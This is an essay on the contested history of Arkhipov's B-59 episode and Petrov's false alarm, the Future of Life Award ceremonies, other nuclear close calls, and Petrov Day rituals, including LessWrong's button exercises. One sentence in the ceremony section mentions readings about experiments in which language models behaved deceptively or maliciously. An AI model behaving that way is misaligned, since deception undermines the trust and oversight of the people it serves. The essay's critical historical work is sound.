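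### Did three officers have to agree?

The three-officer rule goes back to the *Washington Post*'s report from Havana. The National Interest repeats the usual explanation, that a captain and his political officer could normally approve a launch together, but that Arkhipov was also entitled to a say because he was aboard. Peace News states the rule as fact without giving a source, and repeats the common mistake of calling Arkhipov the flotilla's commander.

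No known order contains such a rule. The instructions that veterans and historians have described are these:

- **The written battle instructions.** The passage that Arkhipov quoted covers conventional weapons and does not mention a vote.
- **The rule for nuclear torpedoes.** Mozgovoi wrote that a captain could use one only on a special order from the defence minister, as Drent reports. In Huchthausen's book, a captain opens his secret instructions at sea and finds the same rule. Both authors had interviewed that captain, so the two books may preserve a single man's memory.
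- **The admiral's oral advice.** Ketov recalled Vice-Admiral Rassokha giving three cases for using the nuclear torpedo: a hole in the hull below the water, a hole above it from American fire after surfacing, or an order from Moscow. Rassokha then added, in the quotation that Stricker gives, "I suggest to you, commanders, that you use the nuclear weapons first".

The written rule and the oral advice contradict each other, and a captain out of touch with Moscow might have followed either. Ketov was inconsistent, since he spoke of a written order in the 2012 film. But none of these instructions gave Savitsky authority to fire, because Moscow had sent no order and no witness reports a hole in B-59's hull. If the defence minister alone could release the weapon, agreement among the three officers would not have given them the right to fire it.

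If Stricker is right about the keys, Savitsky could not have loaded the torpedo without the officer who guarded it. That officer had a better claim to a physical veto than Arkhipov did, yet he hardly appears in popular accounts. In Huchthausen's story of the scare on B-130, the equivalent officer was the one who objected.

The three-officer rule may have grown out of Orlov's remark that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov. A captain might discuss any serious decision with his political officer and a senior staff officer, and a reporter could mistake this for a formal requirement. The files on Operation Kama, the submarine part of the Cuban deployment, remain classified, so a written rule could still turn up, but until one does, writers should not present the rule as fact.

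### How do historians judge the evidence?

Savranskaya has collected more evidence on the four submarines than anyone else. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) draws on interviews, Russian books and declassified documents from both sides. It concludes that bad communications and failing equipment "might have prompted" Soviet commanders to contemplate using tactical nuclear weapons on more than one occasion. This cautious claim concerns several commanders under strain and does not depend on one man's refusal.

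She thought a launch could have been catastrophic. In a passage that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes, she wrote that the US Navy would probably have replied with nuclear depth charges, starting "a chain of inadvertent developments". Burr and Blanton add that American carriers had such weapons on board, and a retired American admiral told Burr that there would have been a "nuclear counter-response". Joseph Bouchard, a US Navy captain who had written a study of the naval operations, agreed with Orlov that an accident was the biggest danger, and pointed to cases in which Soviet and American warships had launched torpedoes by mistake. None of this proves that a nuclear exchange at sea would have spread to cities.

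Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, is much more doubtful about the incident. In Meduza's interview *Closer now than ever* (2024), he said the evidence for Arkhipov's role was "all oral history" and not particularly convincing. He had hoped the Russian files released in 2022 would help clarify it, but they contained nothing about it, "which in itself doesn't prove anything". He thought a report from the submarine might still exist.

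He is right that the lack of any mention of the quarrel in the files proves little. The Russian defence ministry declassified the documents in May 2022. According to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, there are just over 30 of them, on subjects such as the planning of the missile deployment, the make-up of the forces, and the conduct of Soviet troops in Cuba. Such documents would be unlikely to mention a quarrel on the bridge of a submarine. Its absence from the commanders' own draft report of December 1962 is more troubling, because that report was partly about B-59's voyage.

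Radchenko makes the evidence sound thinner than it is. He told Meduza that the only evidence was "a piece of oral history" that Savranskaya had unearthed. But Mozgovoi had published Orlov's story years before, and Leonenko and Mikhailov added their own accounts. Documents also support the setting. A Soviet report of 25 September 1962 mentions the plan to give each submarine one nuclear torpedo, and the American logs establish the date and time of the pursuit. However, the evidence for what Savitsky and Arkhipov said, which matters most, is purely oral.

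The Archive accepts more of this testimony than Radchenko does, taking the accounts of Orlov, Ketov, Leonenko and Mikhailov together as confirmation that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But the four accounts do not all describe the same moment. In Orlov's written account, Savitsky loses his temper under water, and Orlov does not describe the scene on the bridge. His account supports the claim that Savitsky once wanted the torpedo ready, but it cannot confirm an order given after surfacing.

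Radchenko later argued in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, that the story rests on "contradictory oral history". He agreed with another historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions causing a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Voorhees compared nine published accounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea* (2023) and also found many contradictions. He concluded that nobody aboard deserves to be called "the man who saved the world", and that the peaceful ending was not due to good luck.

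Plokhy, by contrast, wrote in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, an article that features the encounter with B-59, that the world escaped nuclear war in 1962 more by "sheer luck" than by statesmanship. If a stuck searchlight kept Arkhipov on the bridge long enough to see the *Cony*'s signal, it is hard to deny that luck helped. But Savitsky also had several chances to stop himself, and in Orlov's account he did so before consulting anyone.

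Voorhees's warning against choosing a single hero seems sound. Most likely, Savitsky lost his temper under water and called for the torpedo, then became frightened again on the bridge, where Arkhipov calmed him. Three men from B-59 support the first part. The second part depends on accounts from Leonenko, who was below, and Ketov, who was on another submarine, though Arkhipov's own talk gives it some indirect support.

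### Which claims hold up?

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo | Well supported | A Soviet report from September 1962, and several veterans |
| US ships dropped practice depth charges, and B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October | Well supported | American deck logs, which agree with Orlov |
| An American aircraft alarmed the men on the bridge after B-59 surfaced | Well supported | Arkhipov, Leonenko, Mikhailov and Slaughter, who disagree about whether it fired |
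| Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied under water | Disputed, but likely | Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov report it; the other captains doubted it |
| Savitsky gave a similar order after surfacing | Disputed | Leonenko and Ketov report it; Arkhipov said the captain could not give orders |
| The crew began to act on that order | Disputed | Leonenko's account implies that they did; Ketov said nobody passed it on |
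| Arkhipov calmed Savitsky | Disputed, but likely | Ketov and Leonenko describe it; Orlov mentions only a consultation; Arkhipov was silent |
| Arkhipov made B-59 surface | Unsupported | Orlov says Savitsky decided, and the batteries were nearly flat |
| Three officers had to approve a launch | Unsupported | Press reports of Orlov's remarks in Havana; no known order contains the rule |
| Maslennikov voted to fire and Arkhipov voted against | Unsupported | The same press reports; Orlov's written account has no vote |

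## Why did these two men become the standard examples, and what did the Future of Life Award say of them?

Arms-control specialists already knew both stories when the Future of Life Institute began publicising them. Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), a blog post that misspells Arkhipov's name, discussed B-59 seven years before the institute honoured him. The institute probably did more than anyone else to link Arkhipov and Petrov, by giving them the same prize eleven months apart.

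### The award and the London ceremony

The Future of Life Award is for people who received little recognition at the time but made the present much better than it might have been, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, funds each $50,000 award. Members of the public can nominate candidates, and the institute pays $3,000 to anyone whose nominee it chooses.

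The institute honoured Arkhipov in London on 27 October 2017, exactly 55 years after B-59 surfaced. He had died in 1998, so his daughter Elena and his grandson Sergei accepted the award from Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and president of the institute. Elena said her father had never thought of himself as a hero.

The institute's citation, *55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored* (Davey, 2017), credits Arkhipov with "single-handedly" preventing nuclear war. It says that his captain wanted to launch and that Arkhipov, "with the power of veto", refused. The evidence for a veto is weak, and Orlov's account, which Mozgovoi published, mentions only a consultation.

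Davey also undermines the claim by later writing that Arkhipov eventually convinced Savitsky that the depth charges were signals. An officer with a veto would not have needed to convince anybody. If Arkhipov did convince him, then Savitsky's change of mind helped to prevent the launch, and nobody prevented it single-handedly.

The institute soon described Arkhipov a little more cautiously. In *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2018) wrote that Arkhipov "arguably saved civilization" and listed *The Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and *The Atlantic* among the publications that covered the award.

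### A copied mistake

Davey gives Arkhipov's age in October 1962 as 34, as does Krulwich's *National Geographic* article from the previous year. History Hit's *Vasili Arkhipov* gives his date of birth as 30 January 1926, which makes him 36.

Davey probably took the age from Krulwich. The citation recommends the *National Geographic* article by name, and two writers would be unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Both also write "gonna" in Savitsky's outburst, where the National Security Archive's translation has "We're going to blast them now". But Davey ends the outburst with the Archive's phrase about not disgracing the navy, while Krulwich has "the shame of the fleet". Davey must therefore have used at least one other source, and both writers may have copied the age from somebody else.

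The wrong age does little harm, but Davey states the three-officer rule as fact and leaves out Krulwich's caution. Krulwich introduced the rule as the way the story is "usually told" and warned that the details were controversial.

### The New York ceremony

Petrov's ceremony took place at the Museum of Mathematics in New York on 26 September 2018, the thirty-fifth anniversary of the false alarm. His daughter, also called Elena, collected the award. His son Dmitri missed his flight because the American embassy had delayed his visa, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2018* (2018). Tegmark told the audience that the delay showed how frosty relations with Russia had become, and that such relations made an accidental war more likely.

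The 2018 citation is more careful than Davey's about what its recipient achieved. It says Petrov "helped" to prevent a war and that his judgement "may have" prevented a nuclear strike. It also correctly says that Petrov told his commanders the alarm was false, which many obituaries got wrong.

The citation is less reliable on how Petrov made his decision. He compared the computer's warning with other evidence, including the missing streak on the monitors, but the institute writes that he decided "to ignore algorithms and instead follow his gut instinct". A few paragraphs later, the institute itself mentions that he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, which was one of his reasons.

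The word "algorithms" does not appear in the 2017 citation, or in most earlier accounts of the 1983 alarm, which blame a computer or a satellite. By 2018 people associated the word with automated decisions of every kind, and the institute may have chosen it because it makes a fault in one Soviet warning system sound like an example of a general problem.

Hannah Fry, a mathematician at University College London who had just published a book about algorithms, pointed out that as algorithms replace more human decisions, it is sometimes crucial to keep a human in the loop, which means that a machine cannot complete an action without a person's decision. Petrov fits this description only partly, because the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, so he could contradict it but not hold it back.

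### What did the speakers want people to learn?

Tegmark called Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history" and said the institute was thanking him by supporting his family, which he would have appreciated.

Tallinn expected this century to bring technologies even more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and said "we will badly need more people like Arkhipov". He did not mention AI, but he may well have had it in mind. Kumar's newsletter reports the award alongside the institute's grants for AI safety research and its campaign against autonomous weapons.

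Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize and had worked with the institute on the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons. In London, she urged all states to join the treaty. In New York, she said that "we cannot continue relying on luck and heroes" and that no single person should have such control over everybody's lives.

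Tallinn wanted more people like Arkhipov, while Fihn wanted a world where such people were not needed. Both could be right, because even if governments agreed to disarm tomorrow, officers would have to look after the weapons for years. But an organisation with limited money has to choose between finding and training careful people and campaigning against the weapons.

The case for thanking the two men depends less on the disputed history than larger claims about them do. Podvig thinks a launch in 1983 was very unlikely but still says Petrov deserves the praise. Tegmark's claim that Arkhipov may be the most important person in modern history fails if Savitsky would have calmed down on his own.

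Arkhipov's daughter hoped that powerful people would learn from her father's example and "act within their competence for world peace", which is different from urging them to disobey orders.

### Later winners

The institute has not given the award for a refusal since 2018. The next winner was the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned for the treaty against biological weapons. The 2020 award went to Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege for helping to eradicate smallpox, and the 2021 award to three people who helped to protect the ozone layer. The 2022 and 2023 awards again concerned nuclear war, but went to the scientists who worked on nuclear winter and the makers of two films, *The Day After* and *WarGames*.

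AI safety became an explicit subject of the award in 2024. The winners were James Moor, who helped to define computer ethics; Batya Friedman, who developed a method for building human values into technology; and Steve Omohundro, who studied the basic drives that AI systems might have. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) credits them with giving today's debates their vocabulary. The institute honoured them for their research, rather than for a decision made in a crisis like those of Arkhipov and Petrov.

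### Close calls without a hero

The institute could have found other nuclear cases. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) examined thirteen cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House. Most of these cases have no famous hero, but they concluded that individual decisions, often against protocol, had "on several occasions saved the day".

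One of these cases happened on the same day as the B-59 incident. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet fighters chased it, and the US Air Force in Alaska sent up F-102 fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles. Lewis and colleagues quote the historian Michael Dobbs, who explains that an F-102 pilot flew alone and could have fired by pushing a few buttons. The pilots had more direct control over a nuclear weapon than Arkhipov did, but nobody is known to have wanted to fire one, so the episode doesn't involve a refusal.

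The false alarm of 9 November 1979 is closer to Petrov's. A training tape showing a Soviet attack got into the live American warning network. Bruce Blair described what followed in a message that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed with *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015). Officials twice telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say the country was under attack. Brzezinski was about to urge Carter to retaliate when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false.

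That warning apparently came closer to reaching a national leader than Petrov's did. But Blair does not name the people who found the mistake, and the best-known person in his account was preparing to recommend a nuclear strike.

### Leonard Perroots

Six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its forces practised releasing nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, told his commander, General Billy Minter, that Soviet forces had raised their alert. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that Minter was ready to give the normal response, but Perroots recommended waiting because the Soviet forces were probably reacting to the exercise. The exercise ended a few days later, and the Soviet forces cancelled their alert.

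The Conversation compares Perroots to Petrov and credits the "gut feelings of two soldiers" with saving the world. It says Perroots "did nothing", just as Petrov supposedly did nothing. But Perroots was an intelligence chief who gave sensible advice to his general, Minter, who accepted it, and that is a less exciting story than a junior officer defying a computer.

The documents also came out late. A presidential advisory board reviewed the exercise in 1990 and called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", the National Security Archive reports. The public did not learn of Perroots's part until the government released the board's report in 2015, and he died less than two years later. In a letter that the Archive received on the day he died, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which he had once directed, said it could not find its copy of his account of the episode, according to the Archive's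 *General Leonard H. Perroots who Deescalated Risk of Nuclear War* (2017).

State Department historians found another copy of Perroots's account in CIA files and published it in a volume in February 2021. In it, Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun preparing their own forces in response. The department republished the volume without this material after a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the account. The National Security Archive has since published the missing records.

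Historians also disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. War on the Rocks (2021) argues that people who call it a near miss concentrate on one passage in Perroots's account. This can't be the main reason Perroots is less famous, though, because equally serious doubts about Petrov and Arkhipov have done little to stop people telling their stories.

### The Okinawa missile crew

John Bordne's story is much more dramatic. In 1962 he was a young American airman at a missile site on Okinawa, the Japanese island that the United States then occupied. Kyodo News' *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* first reported his account in March 2015. That October, Aaron Tovish, who ran a disarmament campaign for the organisation Mayors for Peace, published a longer version:

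1. In the early hours of 28 October 1962, a major radios a coded launch order to eight crews, who have 32 nuclear cruise missiles between them.
2. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer at the launch sites, finds that the codes match. But the alert level has not risen to DEFCON 1, the highest, as it should have before a launch. Three of his crew's four targets are also outside the Soviet Union.
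3. Bassett pretends that he did not hear the transmission clearly and asks the major to repeat it. The major reads out the same order.
4. A lieutenant in charge of another crew tells his men to launch. Bassett has two armed airmen sent to shoot him if he tries to do so without further authority.
5. Bassett tells the major either to raise the alert level or to cancel the order, and the major cancels it.

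Six airmen who had been assigned to the Okinawa sites at the time soon disputed Bordne's account in interviews with the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes for its article *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*. Air Force historians found no record of the incident. Kyodo had relied on a second, anonymous veteran to confirm the story, but he told the newspaper that he had been in the power room and had known nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

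*Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025) gives technical reasons to doubt Bordne's story. Mindling had worked on the same type of missile in Germany, and had left the story out of a book on the missiles because he could not corroborate it. A launch officer who served on Okinawa a few years later told him that crews there had no launch keys and did not know their targets. The keys and the crews' knowledge of their targets are both important to Bordne's account. Mindling still thinks that something unusual may have happened that night and that Bordne later remembered it as bigger than it was.

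Blair considered Bordne's story plausible, partly because he knew of other launch orders that Americans had sent by mistake. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has written a book on nuclear accidents, told Stars and Stripes that missing records would not be strong evidence against Bordne, because organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. This is a fair point, but it does not explain why men from the same squadron disagree with Bordne. Without a second witness, the story is too weak to use as an example, except to show how hard such claims are to check.

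### Why these two?

The table compares the four cases on the features most likely to help a story spread.

| | Arkhipov | Petrov | Perroots | Bassett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person says no | In the standard version | Yes | No, he advised his commander | Yes, in Bordne's account |
| Fixed date | 27 October | 26 September | No single day | 28 October |
| Witness or family | Orlov, then Arkhipov's widow and daughter | Petrov, then his children | Perroots, until 2017 | Bordne |
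| Organised sponsor | National Security Archive, then Future of Life Institute | Association of World Citizens, then Future of Life Institute | National Security Archive | Mayors for Peace |
| Short label | "The man who saved the world" | The same | None in common use | None in common use |
| Support from outside the story | American deck logs, for the setting | His commander's memoir | Presidential advisory board's report | None found |

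The Okinawa story did not become a standard example, although it had a date, a witness and a sponsor. Bordne spoke by video to a meeting at the United Nations on 28 October 2015, the anniversary of the supposed order, and Chile's ambassador told the audience that the incident could have changed the course of civilisation. The lack of outside corroboration probably hurt the story most, especially after other missile veterans denied it in print. It also arrived late, thirteen years after Arkhipov became known as the hero of the missile crisis.

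An official report confirms what Perroots did, but no such report exists for Arkhipov. However, Perroots's story has no standoff and no particular day to commemorate, and people remember the name of the exercise, "Able Archer", rather than his. To become a standard example, a story probably needs both a moment when one person says no and a setting that outsiders can confirm, though four cases chosen because their fates are already known cannot prove this.

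The anniversaries mattered to the Future of Life Institute. In 2017, Tegmark said that, thanks to Arkhipov, 27 October was not the fifty-fifth anniversary of World War III, and a year later the institute made the same joke about Petrov's anniversary. It probably also helped that both men were called "the man who saved the world", since an editor who has published one such story can easily be persuaded to publish another.

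Both men's obscurity also seems to have been useful, because writers can keep presenting the same story as a discovery when they believe their readers haven't heard it. Davey called it sobering that "very few have heard of Arkhipov", fifteen years after his story was on the front page of the *International Herald Tribune*. In May 2026, Space Daily still pointed out that hardly anyone in the West had known his name before 2002.

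Other people promoted the stories of Petrov and Arkhipov. Researchers in Oxford, for instance, named a room at the Future of Humanity Institute after Arkhipov, according to the EA Forum's *Vasili Arkhipov*. Petrov himself disliked the praise, and Arkhipov attacked the newspaper that had reported his story.

Scholars of nuclear close calls choose their examples differently from a prize committee, because they can learn just as much from an incident that offers no individual to honour. Benoît Pelopidas, who is known for his work on the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war, co-wrote the 2014 Chatham House report. The report treats human judgement as one factor among several, and its account of B-59 credits Maslennikov as well as Arkhipov with helping to persuade Savitsky. Chatham House (2022) left out B-59 and studied Petrov's false alarm, Able Archer and a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed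 Russia in 1995, partly to compare decisions made in different security conditions.

Secrecy limits the choice of examples. Lewis and colleagues warned that many more incidents might remain unknown. Aghlani, in an article also called *Too Close for Comfort*, added that governments want to avoid embarrassment, so other close calls have probably stayed hidden.

This may help to explain why both standard heroes were Soviet. By the time their stories came out, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and retired officers could talk to journalists and publish memoirs. American officials were still withholding Perroots's account more than thirty years after he wrote it. Lewis and colleagues note that the public knows very little about incidents in China or North Korea, where an officer may have made as good a decision as Petrov's without anyone being free to report it.

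## What is Petrov Day, and what do its participants think it teaches?

Petrov Day is an informal holiday that rationalists and effective altruists observe on 26 September. They organise much of it through LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk that grew out of the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. The EA Forum is its counterpart for effective altruists. Some people mark the day with a candlelit reading at home. From 2019, LessWrong ran exercises in which selected users could take its front page offline. These led to a long argument about which of Petrov's actions people should copy.

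### A blog post in 2007

Yudkowsky (2007) proposed the holiday in *9/26 is Petrov Day*, posted on 26 September 2007 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog he then wrote for. Kimer (2007), in *Petrov Day*, quoted the proposal on another blog two days later. Yudkowsky began with the Korean airliner and the Soviet fear of a first strike, then told the standard version of the alarm. He stated as fact that the Soviet Union would launch on warning, a claim Podvig disputes. But he wrote that Petrov's superiors, not Petrov, would decide whether to start a war.

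He asked his readers, wherever they were, to "take a minute to not destroy the world". He hoped that people who decide not to start nuclear wars might one day be as famous as Britney Spears.

He wrote, incorrectly, that Petrov judged the alarm false "based solely" on a belief that the Americans would not attack with only five missiles. A reader called Aaron3 soon pointed out that Petrov had also mentioned the lack of confirmation from ground radar and the newness of the satellite system, but the sentence stayed. *9/26 is Petrov Day* (Lizka, 2022) reposted the essay on the EA Forum fifteen years later, and a reader called sphor made the same correction. The correction matters because if Petrov weighed several pieces of evidence rather than acting on a single hunch, he is an example of good judgement as well as conscience.

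Another reader, steven, asked whether a nuclear war would really have destroyed the world, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to send Petrov money. Carl Shulman suggested a prize for averting very large disasters, with Petrov as its first winner, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom liked the idea. The Future of Life Institute gave Petrov's family such a prize eleven years later, though there is no evidence that it got the idea from this discussion.

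Arkhipov did not get a lasting holiday of his own. David Althaus published a post called *Vasili Arkhipov Day* on LessWrong on 27 October 2011, but LessWrong's index of Petrov Day posts lists no follow-up.

### The candles

In 2013, members of Citadel, a rationalist group house in Boston, performed a ritual for Petrov Day. Jim Babcock published a revised version the next year so that others could hold their own. In *Petrov Day is September 26*, Babcock (2014) recommended groups of five to ten. He wanted to make the risk of catastrophe "emotionally salient" to people who already accepted it in the abstract. To do this, he set the risk in the context of human history and showed how people had handled it well or badly.

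The participants sit around a table and take turns to read aloud. Each candle stands for an invention, and they usually light a new one from one that is already burning. Babcock (2025), in *The Petrov Day Ceremony*, gives the order as follows:

1. The first candle represents fire and the second language. As the second goes round the table, each person gives their name and the year of their earliest memory.
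2. The third represents farming. Somebody blows it out, because early societies kept forgetting what they had learned, and relights it to represent writing. Everyone writes down the name of the oldest relative they can identify.
3. The fourth represents science. Everyone adds a note of something surprising they learned that week to the pile of names. A reader blows the candle out for the Black Death and relights it for the printing press.
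4. After readings from Galileo, James Watt, Thomas Edison and others, the story reaches Hitler and the atomic bomb. The group lights the fifth candle, for industry.
5. For the Cuban Missile Crisis, somebody holds the fifth candle over the pile of papers and lets wax fall on it during the passage about Arkhipov.
6. The sixth candle represents computers. When the story reaches 1983, a reader holds the fifth candle so close to the papers that a twitch could set them alight. The reader asks, "What would you have done?" Everyone watches the flame and holds their breath.
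7. Two unlit candles represent possible futures. Six people take the lit ones, and the group promises to remember what each invention has given them.

Near the start, somebody points out the nearest fire extinguisher, because there is a small but real danger of fire. Holding a flame over the names of one's relatives probably conveys that kind of risk better than another paragraph about missiles would.

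The later readings are mostly about AI. They include the statistician I. J. Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion", a passage by Yudkowsky, and two recent experiments in which language models behaved deceptively or maliciously. The ceremony also includes Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve within two decades, to show how badly forecasts can fail. Another reading celebrates the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

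Babcock's text is weaker as history. It states that three officers on B-59 had to consent and that Arkhipov alone refused, for which there is no good evidence. After LessWrong published an illustrated version in 2025, a reader wrote that the Boston group had already checked the facts and corrected this passage. The reader blamed the linguist Noam Chomsky for inventing the account, which seems unfair, since the *Washington Post* printed the three-officer rule in October 2002. The reader also pointed out that Petrov had won the Dresden Peace Prize, not the "International Peace Prize". An organiser promised to make the corrections for the following year.

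Other groups adapt the ceremony. The Austin group's *Petrov Day Ceremony* (2023) leaves out Arkhipov and most of the AI readings. It also has a reader say that Petrov reported a false alarm "despite not really knowing this was the case". This wording is an improvement, because Petrov himself put the odds that the alarm was false at about even.

### The red button

By 2016, several groups had added a large red button to their Petrov Day gatherings. Raymond Arnold, who created a winter holiday for rationalists, wrote in *Petrov Day: Discussion of The Button* (2016) that Andrew Rettek had suggested the button and that a LessWrong user called Vaniver had thought of a consequence for pressing it. Arnold described two forms. In one, a single group put a button in the room, and anyone who pressed it ended the party. In the other, two groups in different places each had a button that ended the other's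 party, and the group under attack had two minutes to retaliate.

Boston and New York used the button with Babcock's ceremony, and Arnold thought Berlin and a British group had too. Seattle used it at a more ordinary party with a couple of speeches. Babcock's ceremony works badly with a crowd, and the paired version also let a group that grew too large split into two rival parties.

Arnold saw a risk in this success. He wrote that the simplest and most entertaining part of a ritual spreads fastest, and that he could imagine Petrov Day becoming popular among people who never thought about human extinction. He compared this to what early Christians might have thought of Santa Claus.

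A 2018 game between groups in Seattle and Oxford showed how such games could go wrong by accident. Each group had a cake, which it would not get to eat if the other group attacked. When the clock in Seattle showed that the game had ended, somebody there pressed the button for fun. The clock in Oxford was a second or so behind and had not reached zero, so the attack counted and the Oxford group burned its cake.

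### 2019: nobody uses the codes

In 2019, LessWrong's staff put a red button on the site's front page, and one of them, Ben Pace, sent secret codes to 125 users he trusted. Anyone who pressed the button and entered a valid code would take the front page down for 24 hours, and Pace said he would name them.

Pace (2019), in *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019*, reported that 102 logged-in users pressed the Petrov Day button, some probably by accident because it was so prominently placed. Eighteen of them then entered codes, none of which were valid. Paul Crowley, who had real codes, posted fake ones on Facebook, and two people tried to use them, though one left off the last character.

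Some people were tempted to use the real codes. A user named after a fictional villain threatened to bring the site down at 9 p.m. Jeff Kaufman considered selling the use of his codes and giving the money to a good cause, but other people talked him out of it.

Pace called the day a success. He wanted a tradition in which hundreds of users left the button alone every year, and he connected this with avoiding "unilateralist" action. The term comes from an argument known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose many well-meaning people can each take some step alone, and each makes an imperfect estimate of whether it would do good. The person who most overestimates the benefit will be the one who acts. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that somebody will do something harmful.

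A reader objected that the exercise did not test this, because pressing the button did only harm, so participants had no dilemma to practise on. The reader suggested that LessWrong donate $10,000 to charity if somebody took the page down, to give well-meaning people a reason to do it. Another participant replied that the temptations were already real, since some people would press for fun and others might sell their codes. That is true, but the curse concerns people who are mistaken about the common good, and somebody who presses for fun is not making that mistake. Kaufman's idea came closer to testing for it.

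### 2020: a message from a false administrator

In 2020, Pace emailed codes to 270 people, including many he had never met and some whose real names he did not know. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) includes the email, in which he told recipients that he was trusting them, that their codes would take down LessWrong's front page for 24 hours, and that each person's codes were different so that everyone would know who had used them.

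Chris Leong, one of the recipients, had asked people on Facebook for arguments for and against pressing the button, and had decided to wait until more users were awake. Then a LessWrong account named "petrov_day_admin_account" messaged him that he was one of 30 users chosen for the second part of the experiment. The message said that to keep the site up, at least five of them had to enter their codes within half an hour and at least 20 within six hours. Leong entered his codes about seven minutes later, and the front page went down.

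No administrator had sent the message. The sender later wrote that they belonged to the effective-altruist community, and admitted responsibility on Facebook. Leong could have noticed several warning signs. Pace had contacted him under his own name, both by email and on the site, but the second message came only through the site, from an account Leong did not know. The impostor had also written to two members of LessWrong's staff, who could have exposed the trick if they had been awake.

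When somebody pointed out how quickly he had acted, Leong wrote, "Well, it was just a game." He added that he had not chosen to play or realised how seriously other people took it. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, replied that he felt "a pretty high level of disappointment". He cared about whether people could coordinate to keep the site up, and thought the exercise reinforced important values.

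Several readers defended Leong. One wrote that administrators should not be able to decide on their own to put a user's reputation at stake in a game. Another thought it absurd to email 270 people and expect each of them to give up any time for it. An organiser answered that these were not strangers, since all of them had spent hundreds of hours on the site, and that friends can ask things of each other. But Pace had also included many people he did not know, which weakens that answer.

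Pace accepted that he had chosen the recipients and written the announcements. He said he would test the wording on users next time, and he also planned to explain why the tradition existed. These changes were sensible, but clearer wording would not have stopped a convincing impostor.

The trick also made the exercise much more like Petrov's night, as some readers noticed. Until then, users with codes had only needed to do nothing. Leong received an urgent message, apparently from an official source, warning that something bad would happen unless he acted. There were signs that the message was false, but he had little time to consider them. Petrov decided in just under five minutes, faster than Leong. But Leong still had nearly 23 minutes left, and the worst he could expect from waiting was an inaccessible web page.

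### 2021: two forums

The next year, LessWrong and the EA Forum each gave 100 users codes that could take down the other site for the day. Some readers had found it odd that LessWrong users could previously take down only their own site, and the new arrangement was more like the Cold War.

Both sites stayed up, but Ruby (2021), who ran the LessWrong side, judged in *Petrov Day Retrospective* that the organisers had failed. Ruby had hoped to find 200 people who wanted to belong to a community that does not take destructive actions. Some of those chosen had not wanted the codes.

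The result was also weaker than it sounds, because half of the people who didn't use their codes may not have known they had them. According to Ruby, 70 of the EA Forum's 100 recipients opened the email on the day, but only 30 of LessWrong's did, perhaps because spam filters caught the rest. In 2019, a LessWrong user reported finding his codes in a spam folder after the day was over.

The two sites also disagreed about the tone. Aaron Gertler, who organised the EA Forum's part, admitted in *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) that he had copied most of LessWrong's wording without asking whether the EA Forum's staff agreed with it. He reported that one user had treated the exercise as a game and then received messages warning her that she might lose opportunities in real life if she pressed the button. Ruby wrote that the consequences could extend to people's job prospects.

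Gertler grouped the complaints under consent, spirit and seriousness. He listed Gregory Lewis, Neel Nanda and a user called Khorton among those who objected that nobody had agreed to take part. He found this criticism "unassailable", because someone who ignored the codes looked exactly like someone who was playing along. Ruby similarly conceded that people who disliked the ritual had no way to refuse, since they could only cooperate by doing nothing or press the button, do some damage and lose their friends' respect.

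Peter Wildeford, Jan Kulveit and a user called alexrjl were among those who asked how serious the exercise was meant to be. Ruby argued that it should be very serious, because humanity might face extinction this century and people should practise for such decisions. He also estimated that a day offline would destroy at least $2,700 of value, since LessWrong would cost about $1 million a year to run if it paid market salaries. The calculation assumes that the site is worth more than it costs, and that readers cannot recover the lost value by coming back the next day. In 2019, a user had written that he would hardly notice if the site went down for a day.

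As a remedy, Ruby proposed burning $5,000 to $10,000 if somebody pressed the button, so that everyone could see the loss. He had not gone back to read the comments from 2020, and he apologised for repeating mistakes that readers had pointed out in them. He also promised to consult users earlier. Gertler wanted the EA Forum's future events to be voluntary, clear about their tone and open to everyone, and he doubted that the forum would use the button again.

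### 2022 to 2026: from the button back to the candles

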